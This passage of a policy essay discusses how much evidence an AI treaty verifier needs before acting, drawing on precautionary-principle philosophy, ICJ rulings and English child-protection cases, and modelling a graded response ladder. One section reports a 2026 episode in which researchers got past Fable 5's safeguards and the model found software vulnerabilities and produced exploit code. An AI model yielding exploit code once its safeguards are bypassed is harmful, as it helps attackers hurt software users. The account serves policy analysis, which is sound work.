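Gardiner's rule would thus almost never justify a breach finding. Even a request for records that imposes little burden fails the second condition, because it cannot guarantee that the secretariat will stop anything. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules that usually disagree with maximin agree with it when a precaution imposes almost no burden and is certain to work, so the easy case gives little guidance about harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further,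 using precautionary practices in navigation to argue that nobody can rank such different practices on a single scale from weak to strong.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and prominent critic of strong precautionary principles, has defended a narrower one for catastrophic risks. He accepts that special measures can make sense even when regulators cannot reliably estimate the probability of the worst case, but he would still weigh their costs and any new risks they create. His principle would apply to a training run that might produce a model that could enable a pandemic, but not to an ordinary run that was declared late. The secretariat would still have to consider what an accusation might provoke.

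The case for precaution may not depend on the probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than ambiguity-aversion. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, whereas risk-avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

In a simple model, a risk-avoidant secretariat squares the chance of escaping each choice's bad outcome, which makes that chance count for less. Suppose, as before, that a missed breach does 9 units of harm and a false finding does 1. At 7% confidence, silence has a 93% chance of doing no harm, which counts as about 86%. The weighted harm of silence is therefore 0.14 × 9, or about 1.2. The weighted harm of declaring a breach is about 1, so the secretariat declares one. Its threshold falls from 10% to just under 6%.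 If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would stay at 50%, because the secretariat gives extra weight to both. This kind of risk-avoidance supports a somewhat lower threshold when a missed breach is clearly worse, and it avoids maximin's absurd result of accusing everyone.

### When both courses could be catastrophic

A rule against any action that might end in catastrophe would forbid the secretariat to declare a breach, because a false finding could lead to war, and would also forbid it to stay silent, because a hidden run could be catastrophic too. Steel describes this problem as half of a dilemma that critics raise against the precautionary principle. They call the principle trivial if it means only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and incoherent if it requires action against every plausible and serious hazard,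 since the action may be hazardous too.

Defenders often reply that a threat must reach some minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. This excludes far-fetched dangers, but Steel objects that the contradiction returns when the precaution's own harm also reaches the minimum. Suppose the minimum is a 1% chance of disaster. If the suspected run has a 5% chance of leading to disaster and an accusation has a 2% chance of leading to war, the principle applies to both, and the secretariat again can't use it to choose between them.

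Per Sandin, another philosopher, suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. Antibiotics given before surgery, for example, would be judged as a precaution against infection, without counting the separate danger that bacteria will become resistant. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm in this way. The problem is worse for the secretariat, which would have to ignore the risk that its own accusation would lead to war.

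Another reply relies on the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel thinks this fails as a defence of environmental regulation, because a government that imposes a regulation causes any harm that results from it. For a breach finding, the distinction favours the accused party, because the secretariat would cause the damage from a false accusation but would only have failed to prevent the damage from a hidden run.

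Steel thinks the best answer is a precise form of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk. One part of this is consistency, which requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. In the example with a 1% minimum, an accusation fails this test because its 2% risk of war would also trigger the principle. A request for managed access would pass if it carried only a 0.1% risk of war.

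This is an improvement, because it makes the secretariat apply the same standard to its own response as to the threat, and it often favours milder measures. But it doesn't determine the standard of proof. With a minimum of 3% instead of 1%, the 5% danger from the run would still count but the 2% danger of war would not, and the accusation would become acceptable. States would have to fix the minimum before a case arose, or an accuser could choose whichever figure gave the answer it wanted.

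### How much evidence it takes to accept a claim

Precaution can also affect what people should accept as true. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Steel credits its classic statement to Richard Rudner in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. That decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

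The secretariat could mistakenly accept that the site complied or that it hid a run. If a hidden run would be very dangerous, the secretariat should want strong evidence before accepting that the site complied. Weak evidence would still not be enough to accept that the site hid a run, because a mistake about that would also harm people. At 20% confidence in a breach, the secretariat might reasonably accept neither claim. Inductive risk can make it easier to conclude that a breach cannot be ruled out without making it easier to conclude that one occurred.

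Steel reports that the most common objection to the argument is that it depends on an outdated view of what it means to accept a hypothesis, namely to act as if it were true. Critics say scientists could instead report how probable a hypothesis is and leave decisions about how to act to others. This objection has less force against a breach finding, because making one is an action with consequences for the accused party.

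Even a probability reported without a verdict may depend on earlier judgments about which errors are worse. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of mistakes matter when scientists classify their evidence, as well as when they draw conclusions from it. She discussed studies of dioxin in which experts looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. An analyst deciding whether ten weeks of power readings look like training is in a similar position. If she counts every doubtful pattern as training, she will miss fewer runs but raise more false alarms, and her choice will affect the probability of a breach that the secretariat later reports.

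Even when precaution justifies acting on weak evidence, an accuser's fears and wishes are not evidence of a breach. The harm from missing a prohibited training run can be a reason to act at 20% confidence, but it doesn't justify raising that confidence to 60%. Neither does a government's hope of finding its rival guilty.

### Developers that restrict their own models

AI companies already take precautions when they cannot show that a model is safe. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of security and misuse safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology under its safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological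 harm.

Anthropic took the same approach to individual requests when it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and block any that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic chose this low threshold so that fewer dangerous requests would get through, knowing that it would also refuse more innocent users and that users would find it frustrating.

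A company's decision to restrict its own model is easier to justify than an accusation based on similar evidence. The company does not claim that anyone broke a rule. It bears much of the loss, though its customers bear some too, and it can run more tests and relax the restriction if the results are good. It also has little reason to exaggerate the danger, since it would usually rather sell the product. A government that accuses a rival may gain from the accusation even if it is false, and it depends on the rival for access to the best evidence.

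"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for a developer because a developer can sometimes meet it. A state accused of hiding a training run almost never could, because even a test that finds nothing leaves some chance of a breach. If an accuser only had to say it could not rule out a breach, it could make a finding against any large country at any time.

### The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

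The US directive that shut down two Anthropic models for 18 days is a case between a company's restraint and an accusation against another state, since a government acted against a company that objected to the evidence. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

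The main evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had prompted Fable in a way that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took this to officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

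The Commerce Secretary sent a letter that afternoon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to have a licence to supply the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards.

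Officials gave a much more serious account in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix a problem. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks argues that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

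The news site Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence supported this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company.

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got something out of Fable that its safeguards should have blocked. They disagreed about whether this exposed a dangerous ability that people could not easily get elsewhere. Finding a narrow bypass is weak evidence on that question. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has bypasses of this kind. If that is right, researchers would be about as likely to find one in a well-protected model as in a poorly protected one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Testing whether weaker models could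 do the same things would be more useful.

Anthropic ran that comparison and found that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and a later version of Fable's safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

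Anthropic had a stake in these results, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the research from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they pointed out that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some export restrictions on advanced models, questioned whether security was the real motive.

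The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

The strongest defence of the directive is that officials had to decide quickly. A large company with a stake in Anthropic had acted against its own financial interest by warning them, and others had called too. An official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If the danger had been real, a temporary shutdown would have done little harm compared with the major cyberattack it prevented. Reassuring results from later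 tests do not show that the first decision was unreasonable.

However, the shutdown was a poor precaution even on that view. If attackers could get the same help from other models, taking Fable away would not have stopped them. It also took a tool away from people who use AI to find and repair flaws, so it may have increased the danger it was supposed to reduce. On the day of the directive, Anthropic was already saying that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials could easily have tested that claim on a few of those models before cutting off a product that, by the company's account, hundreds of millions of people used.

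Anthropic argued afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their current proposal would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. The scale would still give governments no guidance on what to do while the score is in doubt, the situation officials faced on 12 June.

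## Why courts ask for stronger proof of graver charges

International judges reason in almost the opposite direction from precautionary writers. They consider it a grave act to declare that a state has done something terrible, because the declaration can disgrace the country for generations and give other governments grounds to act against it. They therefore think a court should be fully convinced before it declares such a breach, and surer still when the charge is worse. Such a judge would want more proof to find that a state hid a pandemic-related training run than to find that it filed its paperwork late.

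This approach is clearest at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that settles legal disputes between states. Its judges had to develop the rule themselves because neither the court's Statute nor its Rules set a standard of proof, and national practice varies too much to supply one (Farnelli, 2022, *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof*). English judges use different standards for civil and criminal cases, while French, Italian and German judges ask whether the evidence has convinced them and whether they can explain why.

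### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, its minesweepers found a newly laid minefield at the same spot. Britain barely argued that Albania, which said it had no navy, had laid the mines itself. The ICJ therefore concentrated on two other accusations in the Corfu Channel case (1949), that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay the mines and that it had at least known about them and failed to warn anyone.

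Britain relied on a naval officer named Kovacic to prove collusion. He testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after. Britain added that Yugoslavia was Albania's ally and the only neighbouring state with mines of that type. The court sent two experts to the port to check the story. But Kovacic had not seen the ships lay any mines in Albanian waters, and some of his evidence only repeated what others had told him. The judges held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than this, and rejected it.

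The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, although Britain had only circumstantial evidence of this. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the minefield was found, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the whole field would have taken more than two hours. The court's experts tested on a moonless night whether a lookout could have missed the minelaying. From an Albanian observation post, they heard a small unlit ship at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the destroyers, which Albanian lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion.

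The judges reached this result without lowering the standard, since they required inferences that left "no room for reasonable doubt". Britain won on the lesser accusation because the evidence was enough to prove it.

The court also held in this case that a state's control over its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask it to explain what happened there, and it cannot simply reply that it doesn't know. Because the state's control makes direct proof hard to obtain, its accusers may rely more freely on indirect evidence. A secretariat that followed this ruling could not treat the locked hall at the data centre as proof of a hidden run, but it could give more weight to the power readings and missing chips.

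### A missile and a mine in the Gulf

In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, American forces destroyed several Iranian oil platforms. Iran told the ICJ that the attacks broke a 1955 treaty protecting freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States replied that it had acted to protect its security after an Iranian missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and an Iranian mine hit the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine.

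The evidence about the missile was technical and conflicting. The evidence about the mine was stronger, because investigators had found similar mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including some aboard an Iranian ship. The court still called it "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The United States therefore proved neither accusation and could not justify its attacks as self-defence. Iran's claim also failed, because the court found that the attacks had not breached the treaty's protection of commerce.

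In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), the British judge Rosalyn Higgins agreed with rejecting both countries' claims but criticised how the court had handled the evidence. She wrote that lawyers broadly accepted that a more serious accusation calls for more reliable evidence, but that states had little other guidance on what would satisfy the judges. The court had discussed the missile over 15 paragraphs and the mine in one. Higgins considered the mine evidence weighty on any test, but she took no position on whether the court had judged it correctly, because without a stated standard nobody could tell why it had fallen short.

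A treaty that required "more" proof of graver breaches would have the same problem. The secretariat could dismiss evidence against a friendly state as merely suggestive, then accept similar evidence against an unfriendly one, and nobody could show that it had changed its standard.

### Genocide in Bosnia and Myanmar

Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of committing genocide during the Bosnian war of the 1990s, and of failing to prevent and punish it. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because the case concerned a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. In Bosnia v. Serbia, the ICJ (2007) set a standard much closer to Serbia's. It required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for the people who committed it. It required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness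 of the allegation" for the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide.

Much of Bosnia's evidence came from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges gave great weight to the tribunal's findings after full trials and none to a prosecutor's decision to charge someone with genocide. The trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik showed why. In 2005, the tribunal let a genocide charge against him go ahead because the evidence could have supported a conviction. A year later, after hearing the whole case, it acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved the necessary intent.

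Bosnia also wanted to see passages that Serbia had blacked out of its Supreme Defence Council's documents as military secrets. The ICJ turned down both of Bosnia's requests for full copies, saying it had plenty of other evidence, though the judges noted the suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from Serbia's refusal. An accused party can benefit from hiding documents if the accuser must meet a very high standard of proof without them.

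The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but it did not find that Serbia had. According to the ICJ's *Press Release No. 2007/8* (2007), Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide and had failed to cooperate fully with the tribunal. The standard of proof was only one reason the court did not hold Serbia responsible for the genocide itself, because the court also applied a demanding legal test for when a state controls an armed group abroad.

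The effect of the standard is easier to see in the charge of complicity. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Serbian leaders knew, when they gave this help, that a genocide was about to happen or was under way. Failure to prevent genocide was much easier to prove, because Bosnia had to show only that Serbia knew, or should have known, of a serious danger. The success of that charge therefore does little to show whether "a high level of certainty" is lower than "fully conclusive". Farnelli notes that such phrases may just be different names for a few familiar standards.

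On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The ruling showed that genocide can be proved against a state, which had been open to doubt since 2007. The judges kept the "fully conclusive" standard, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

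Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. The Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains that the court still required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct, but held that such intent can exist alongside a military aim. The majority thought a wish to punish the population could not explain the scale and methods of the violence. They also considered a network of Facebook accounts the army had organised to portray the Rohingya as a threat, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

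Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that the six dissenters questioned whether the evidence of intent met the required standard. All 15 judges had the same evidence, so even a long-established phrase such as "fully conclusive" evidently leaves much to each judge's own sense of how sure they need to be.

### Reasons for the rule

The judgments state the rule but give little argument for it. Bills (2025) argues in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* that the court's practice comes mainly from its sensitivity to the states that appear before it. On her account, the judges are protecting states' sovereignty and reputations, and they want states to accept the outcome as legitimate. She finds that the judges are most restrained when the stakes are high.

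We can express these concerns with the threshold formula, F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a false finding and M is the harm of a missed breach. F includes the harm of condemnation. If a court wrongly declares that a state committed genocide, the disgrace also falls on citizens who had no part in the government's decisions.

F also includes the harm from what a finding allows other states to do. In the Gulf case, a finding that Iran had laid the mine would have helped the United States to claim that it had used force lawfully. The consequences matter even more if they are automatic. Dale observes that mandatory minimum sentences can prevent a judge from fitting the punishment to the case. An AI treaty that attached fixed sanctions to every breach finding would create the same problem, because the accused party would suffer them in full even if the evidence barely met the secretariat's threshold.

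Lawyers also presume that states comply with their obligations until someone proves otherwise. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the accuser and may justify starting from a low probability of breach, but it doesn't determine how sure the court must be before finding one. It also applies equally to minor and grave charges, so it can't explain why grave charges should need more proof.

The court's need to protect its own authority is harder to weigh as a reason for demanding stronger proof. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some way, and it has no police force to carry out its judgments. One notorious mistake could make governments less willing to submit to it. An AI secretariat would also depend on governments, especially for access to data centres. But a verifier that never found against a powerful state would lose authority too.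 If judges are cautious partly to keep governments cooperating, as Bills's account implies, then some of their caution protects the court more than it protects states that are wrongly accused.

### Unlikely acts and higher thresholds

"Graver charges need stronger evidence" can mean two things. Serious acts may be less likely than minor ones, so a court needs more evidence to be equally confident that one occurred. Or the court may require more confidence before it finds the charge proved. Two English child-protection cases show the difference.

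The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided Re H in 1996. A 15-year-old girl had accused her mother's partner of sexually abusing her over many years. A jury acquitted him of rape, and the local council then sought care orders to protect her three younger sisters. The trial judge was more than a little suspicious of the man but refused to make the orders because he did not find the abuse proved. The Lords upheld the refusal by three votes to two.

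Lord Nicholls, for the majority, said that the standard remained the balance of probabilities however serious the allegation. But he said a court should take into account that serious acts are usually rarer than minor ones. For example, a stepfather is less likely to have repeatedly raped his stepdaughter than to have lost his temper and slapped her, so it takes stronger evidence to show that the rapes probably happened.

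Some lawyers took this to mean that serious allegations had to meet a higher standard. English law had once been more open to that idea. Farnelli quotes Lord Denning saying in 1950 that neither civil nor criminal cases have an absolute standard and that the degree of proof depends on the subject matter. In Re B, in 2008, the Lords rejected a higher standard for serious allegations in child-protection cases. Lady Hale said that the standard doesn't change with the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences. She also denied that serious acts are always improbable, since drug abuse is common even though murder is rare. Likelihood also depends on the circumstances. An animal in a London park is probably a dog, but it may be a lion if it is standing next to the zoo's lion enclosure and the door is open.

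Lord Nicholls's point fits the expected-cost rule. A lower prior means that the court needs stronger evidence, but the threshold stays where it was.

Raising the threshold itself needs another justification. Suppose the harm of a false finding (F) and the harm of a missed breach (M) are both 10 for a minor breach, and M rises to 100 for a grave one. If F stays at 10, the threshold should fall to about 9%. For it to rise to 90%, F would have to reach 900. So anyone who wants a higher threshold for graver charges must think the harm of a false finding grows faster than the harm of a missed breach.

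A judge can easily count an act's rarity against the accuser twice, first by starting from a low prior and then by raising the threshold of proof.

The gravest AI breaches may not be especially unlikely. A government has little reason to hide a training run that will produce an ordinary model, and much more reason to hide one that might give it a decisive cyberweapon. The general frequency of breaches also matters less once investigators know that something unusual has happened. Secret minefields are rare, but the Corfu Channel contained one, and the judges thought it improbable that Albania didn't know about it. At the data centre, the secretariat knows that the chips drew nearly full power for ten weeks. It has to compare the likelihood of a hidden run with that of other explanations, such as an exceptional amount of commercial work, which may also be unusual.

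### Judging the past and preventing harm

One objection to copying the ICJ's rule is that courts mostly judge harm that has already happened. By the time the ICJ ruled on Srebrenica, the victims had been dead for more than 11 years. If the court was wrong to clear Serbia of genocide, its mistake denied their families recognition and perhaps compensation, but it could not cause any of those deaths. M covers only harm that a correct finding would have prevented, so it does not grow in proportion to the gravity of the crime, while the disgrace of a false finding does. In a case like this, F may well grow faster than M, as it must to justify a higher threshold.

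A secretariat that suspects a training run is still under way may be able to stop it. M then includes much of the damage the model could do, so it grows with the danger. The same formula could therefore support a high threshold for the ICJ and a much lower one for the secretariat.

The difference is smaller in some cases. The Myanmar judgment ordered the country to guarantee that the violations would not happen again, and a finding against one government may deter others. A verifier can also be too late to stop a run, in which case its finding may be almost as backward-looking as a judgment about a massacre.

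The English cases are a better comparison because the council in Re H was trying to protect three girls from harm rather than punish the man. The law allowed a care order if a child was likely to suffer significant harm. The Lords read "likely" generously, as a real possibility that a court could not sensibly ignore. But the majority held that this possibility had to rest on facts that the council had shown to be more likely than not. The council's case depended entirely on the older girl's allegations, which it had not proved, so it had no basis for claiming that her sisters were in danger. Lord Browne-Wilkinson dissented because he thought strong but unproven suspicions could establish a real risk.

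Decision theory supports the dissent. If there is a 40% chance that a man abused one girl, her sisters are at considerable risk, and treating the 40% as zero ignores that risk. The majority's rule will leave some children with dangerous people, but breaking up families on suspicion alone is a serious harm too, and the rule prevents councils from doing that. In Re B the Lords unanimously refused to relax the rule.

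Defenders of the courts' approach can reply that a finding condemns the accused party whatever its purpose. If the secretariat announces that a state secretly trained a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the state suffers the same disgrace, and other governments gain the same grounds to retaliate, whether the secretariat wanted to punish the state or prevent an attack. The protective motive may increase M, because there is still harm to prevent, but it does not reduce F.

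This is a good reason for caution about findings, but not for doing nothing until the secretariat can make one. The ICJ itself acts before it makes findings. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia brought the case against Myanmar, the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence, almost seven years before it decided whether Myanmar had committed genocide. At the early stage, the judges assess the facts only provisionally, so they can order protection without declaring anyone guilty.

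The public may not distinguish a provisional order from a finding. Bills points out that news coverage of a similar early order, in South Africa's case against Israel, described it as a ruling on genocidal acts, though the court had made no such ruling. A provisional order can therefore cause some of the reputational harm of a finding. It may also fail to protect anything. In November 2026, the court found that Myanmar had breached the instruction to preserve evidence.

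## Keeping one threshold for the finding and grading the response

The ICJ's early orders in the Myanmar case suggest another way to handle doubtful evidence. A treaty could require high confidence, say 90%, before anyone may declare a breach of any red line, but let the verifier take less burdensome and more reversible steps much earlier. At 5% confidence the secretariat could question the operator of the suspicious data centre, and at 30% it could ask for a halt, without claiming that anyone had broken a rule.

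People who favour low thresholds would get much of the early action they want, while the accusation itself would still need strong proof. This arrangement works only if the early measures do most of the good that a finding would have done. Researchers studying AI treaties have written little about this stage. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect violations but leave to future work what responses should follow and how to keep them proportionate.

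### Responses to ambiguous evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists five options, in order of increasing severity, for a verifier whose evidence is inconclusive. The mildest is to ask for an explanation. For this option, the paper draws on Allan Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Krass wanted treaty partners to set up a permanent commission of experts solely to preserve the agreement, by dealing promptly and objectively with ambiguities and misunderstandings. SIPRI records that some arms control treaties only told the parties to "consult and co-operate".

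The United States and the Soviet Union had such a commission for their nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s. *The Verification Issue*, a hostile account from the Heritage Foundation, lists it among the justifications for looser verification then, because people assumed that each side could bring complaints there and expect a satisfactory response. The criticism is partly fair, because although a commission makes it easier to ask questions, the verifier still needs other evidence if the accused party lies.

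The next option is a focused investigation of the site, organisation or employees in doubt. The verifier might interview more staff, sample more chips or assign more analysts and satellites than it could afford to everywhere. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an ambiguous finding by re-establishing a facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues think the expense has the useful side effect of giving the inspected party a reason to avoid causing doubts.

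If doubts remain, the verifier could seek more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. A routine compliance test might reveal only a yes or a no, to protect commercial and military secrets. A test that released a few kilobytes would tell the verifier more but might leak algorithms or small amounts of data. At the extreme, the verifier's staff would read the developer's code. Such access needs the accused party's cooperation, and Krass considered on-site inspection much less useful than many people in the West believed.

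In an emergency, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the developer switches off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. This would be expensive, and it would rule out a continuing violation only on clusters the verifier knows about, not at a hidden facility.

The last option is a partial penalty, which the enforcing states would apply at reduced strength or only with some probability. It is meant to deter a state from splitting a large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. A partial penalty is harder to justify than the other measures because it may punish an innocent party without producing evidence or stopping a training run.

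Baker and colleagues also mention that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a separate violation. The secretariat might be only 36% sure of a hidden run but 99% sure that the government had refused access to the locked hall. It could then declare the refusal a breach without lowering its standard of proof, much as Britain won on the lesser charge in the Corfu Channel case. The treaty would have to define exactly what access a state owes, or a government would commit a breach by protecting a real military secret.

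### When to climb a rung

A response ladder needs a rule for when to move up. Each rung has a cost if the accused party complied and a gain if it did not. What matters is how much the next rung adds to each, compared with the rung below. Let c be the added cost and g the added gain, with p again the confidence in a breach. Climbing is worthwhile when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

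p > c / (c + g)

This is the two-option formula applied to neighbouring rungs. The figures in the table are invented, and each total is measured against doing nothing.

| Rung | Total cost if the party complied | Total gain if it did not | Added cost | Added gain | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Inspection | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 15 | 6% |
| Pause | 10 | 60 | 9 | 40 | 18% |
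| Sanctions | 40 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

If sanctions were the only response, the secretariat should impose them once the probability of a breach reaches 40/(40 + 80), or about 33%. If it can also order a pause, the threshold for sanctions rises to 60%, because a pause already secures most of the gain with a quarter of the loss.

At the suspicious data centre, with a prior of 2%, the power alarm alone brought confidence to about 16%, so the secretariat should inspect. With the missing chips as well, confidence was about 36%, which justifies a pause but not sanctions. The secretariat can also use the rule to decide when to scale back its response. Suppose only the alarm has gone off, and an inspection that would find a hidden run 80% of the time finds nothing. Confidence falls from 16% to about 4%, and the secretariat should go back to asking questions.

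Some steps may be useless. If the accused government can stall inspectors for months, the total gain from an inspection might be only 6. Moving from questions to an inspection would then require 47% confidence, but at 15% confidence a pause would already be better than questions. The secretariat should therefore skip the inspection as a separate step.

Declaring a breach can be treated as one more step in the graded response. By the time the secretariat considers it, a pause or sanctions may have stopped the run, so the declaration adds little protection. It still adds the disgrace and the grounds for retaliation that worried the ICJ's judges. If declaring a breach adds 45 units of harm when the party complied and 5 units of gain when it did not, the threshold is a 90% probability of breach (45/50). The same weighing of expected harms that supports acting early can therefore support a high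 standard for the finding.

Governments may also insist that sanctions wait for a finding. To illustrate what would be lost by waiting, the table applies four policies to the hypothetical caseload of 200 doubtful cases, using the same invented losses and gains.

| Policy | Compliant parties sanctioned | Breaches with no response | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions at 90%, otherwise nothing | 2 | 62 | 2,960 |
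| Sanctions above 33%, otherwise nothing | 28 | 8 | 6,240 |
| Full ladder, with sanctions from 60% | 10 | 0 | 6,428 |
| Ladder, with sanctions only after a finding at 90% | 2 | 0 | 6,028 |

Waiting for a finding reduces the full ladder's net gain by about 6% and spares 8 compliant parties from sanctions, a trade many governments would accept. But the full ladder is only slightly better than a well-chosen single threshold, and waiting makes it slightly worse than one. The main advantage of waiting over the single threshold is that it sanctions 2 compliant parties instead of 28.

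The result depends heavily on how much good the pause does. If it did only half as much, perhaps because much of the work had moved to a hidden site, the net gain of the policy in the last row would fall to 4,408, and a single threshold of 33% for sanctions would be clearly better. Anyone who proposes a high standard for findings and sanctions should therefore have to show that the earlier measures would work.

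### Graded verdicts in criminal law

Criminal courts have sometimes matched the punishment to the strength of the evidence. In continental Europe in the late Middle Ages, full proof of a crime meant a confession or two witnesses who agreed. A judge who had only strong circumstantial evidence could still convict and impose a milder punishment. Modern courts officially give the same sentence whether the evidence barely proves guilt or leaves no doubt.

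Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, show that giving everyone convicted the same sentence wastes information about the strength of the evidence. They start from the best system with two verdicts, acquittal and conviction, and split the convictions into stronger and weaker cases. The stronger group keeps the original sentence and the weaker group gets a shorter one. The original sentence was set so that lengthening it slightly would do as much harm to the innocent people among all those convicted as it would do good by punishing the guilty. The weaker group contains a larger share of innocent people, so that sentence is too harsh for them. Shortening it is an improvement even when the model accounts for deterrence, and nobody faces a new conviction or a longer sentence than under the old system.

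A treaty could copy this by attaching lighter sanctions to a finding made at 91% confidence than to one made at 99%. That would make automatic sanctions less harsh in borderline cases.

The proof doesn't support punishing anyone below the threshold, for example with a partial penalty at 40% confidence. Picinali's *Justice In-Between* does make a decision-theoretic case for a verdict between acquittal and conviction, with penalties that rise with the probability of guilt. The usual objection is that this lets the state punish people whose guilt it has not proved. Siegel and Strulovici quote Talia Fisher, a leading advocate of such penalties, conceding that this is a strong case against them. The objection applies to partial sanctions on a state, but much less to inspections and pauses, whose purpose is to find out what happened and limit the damage.

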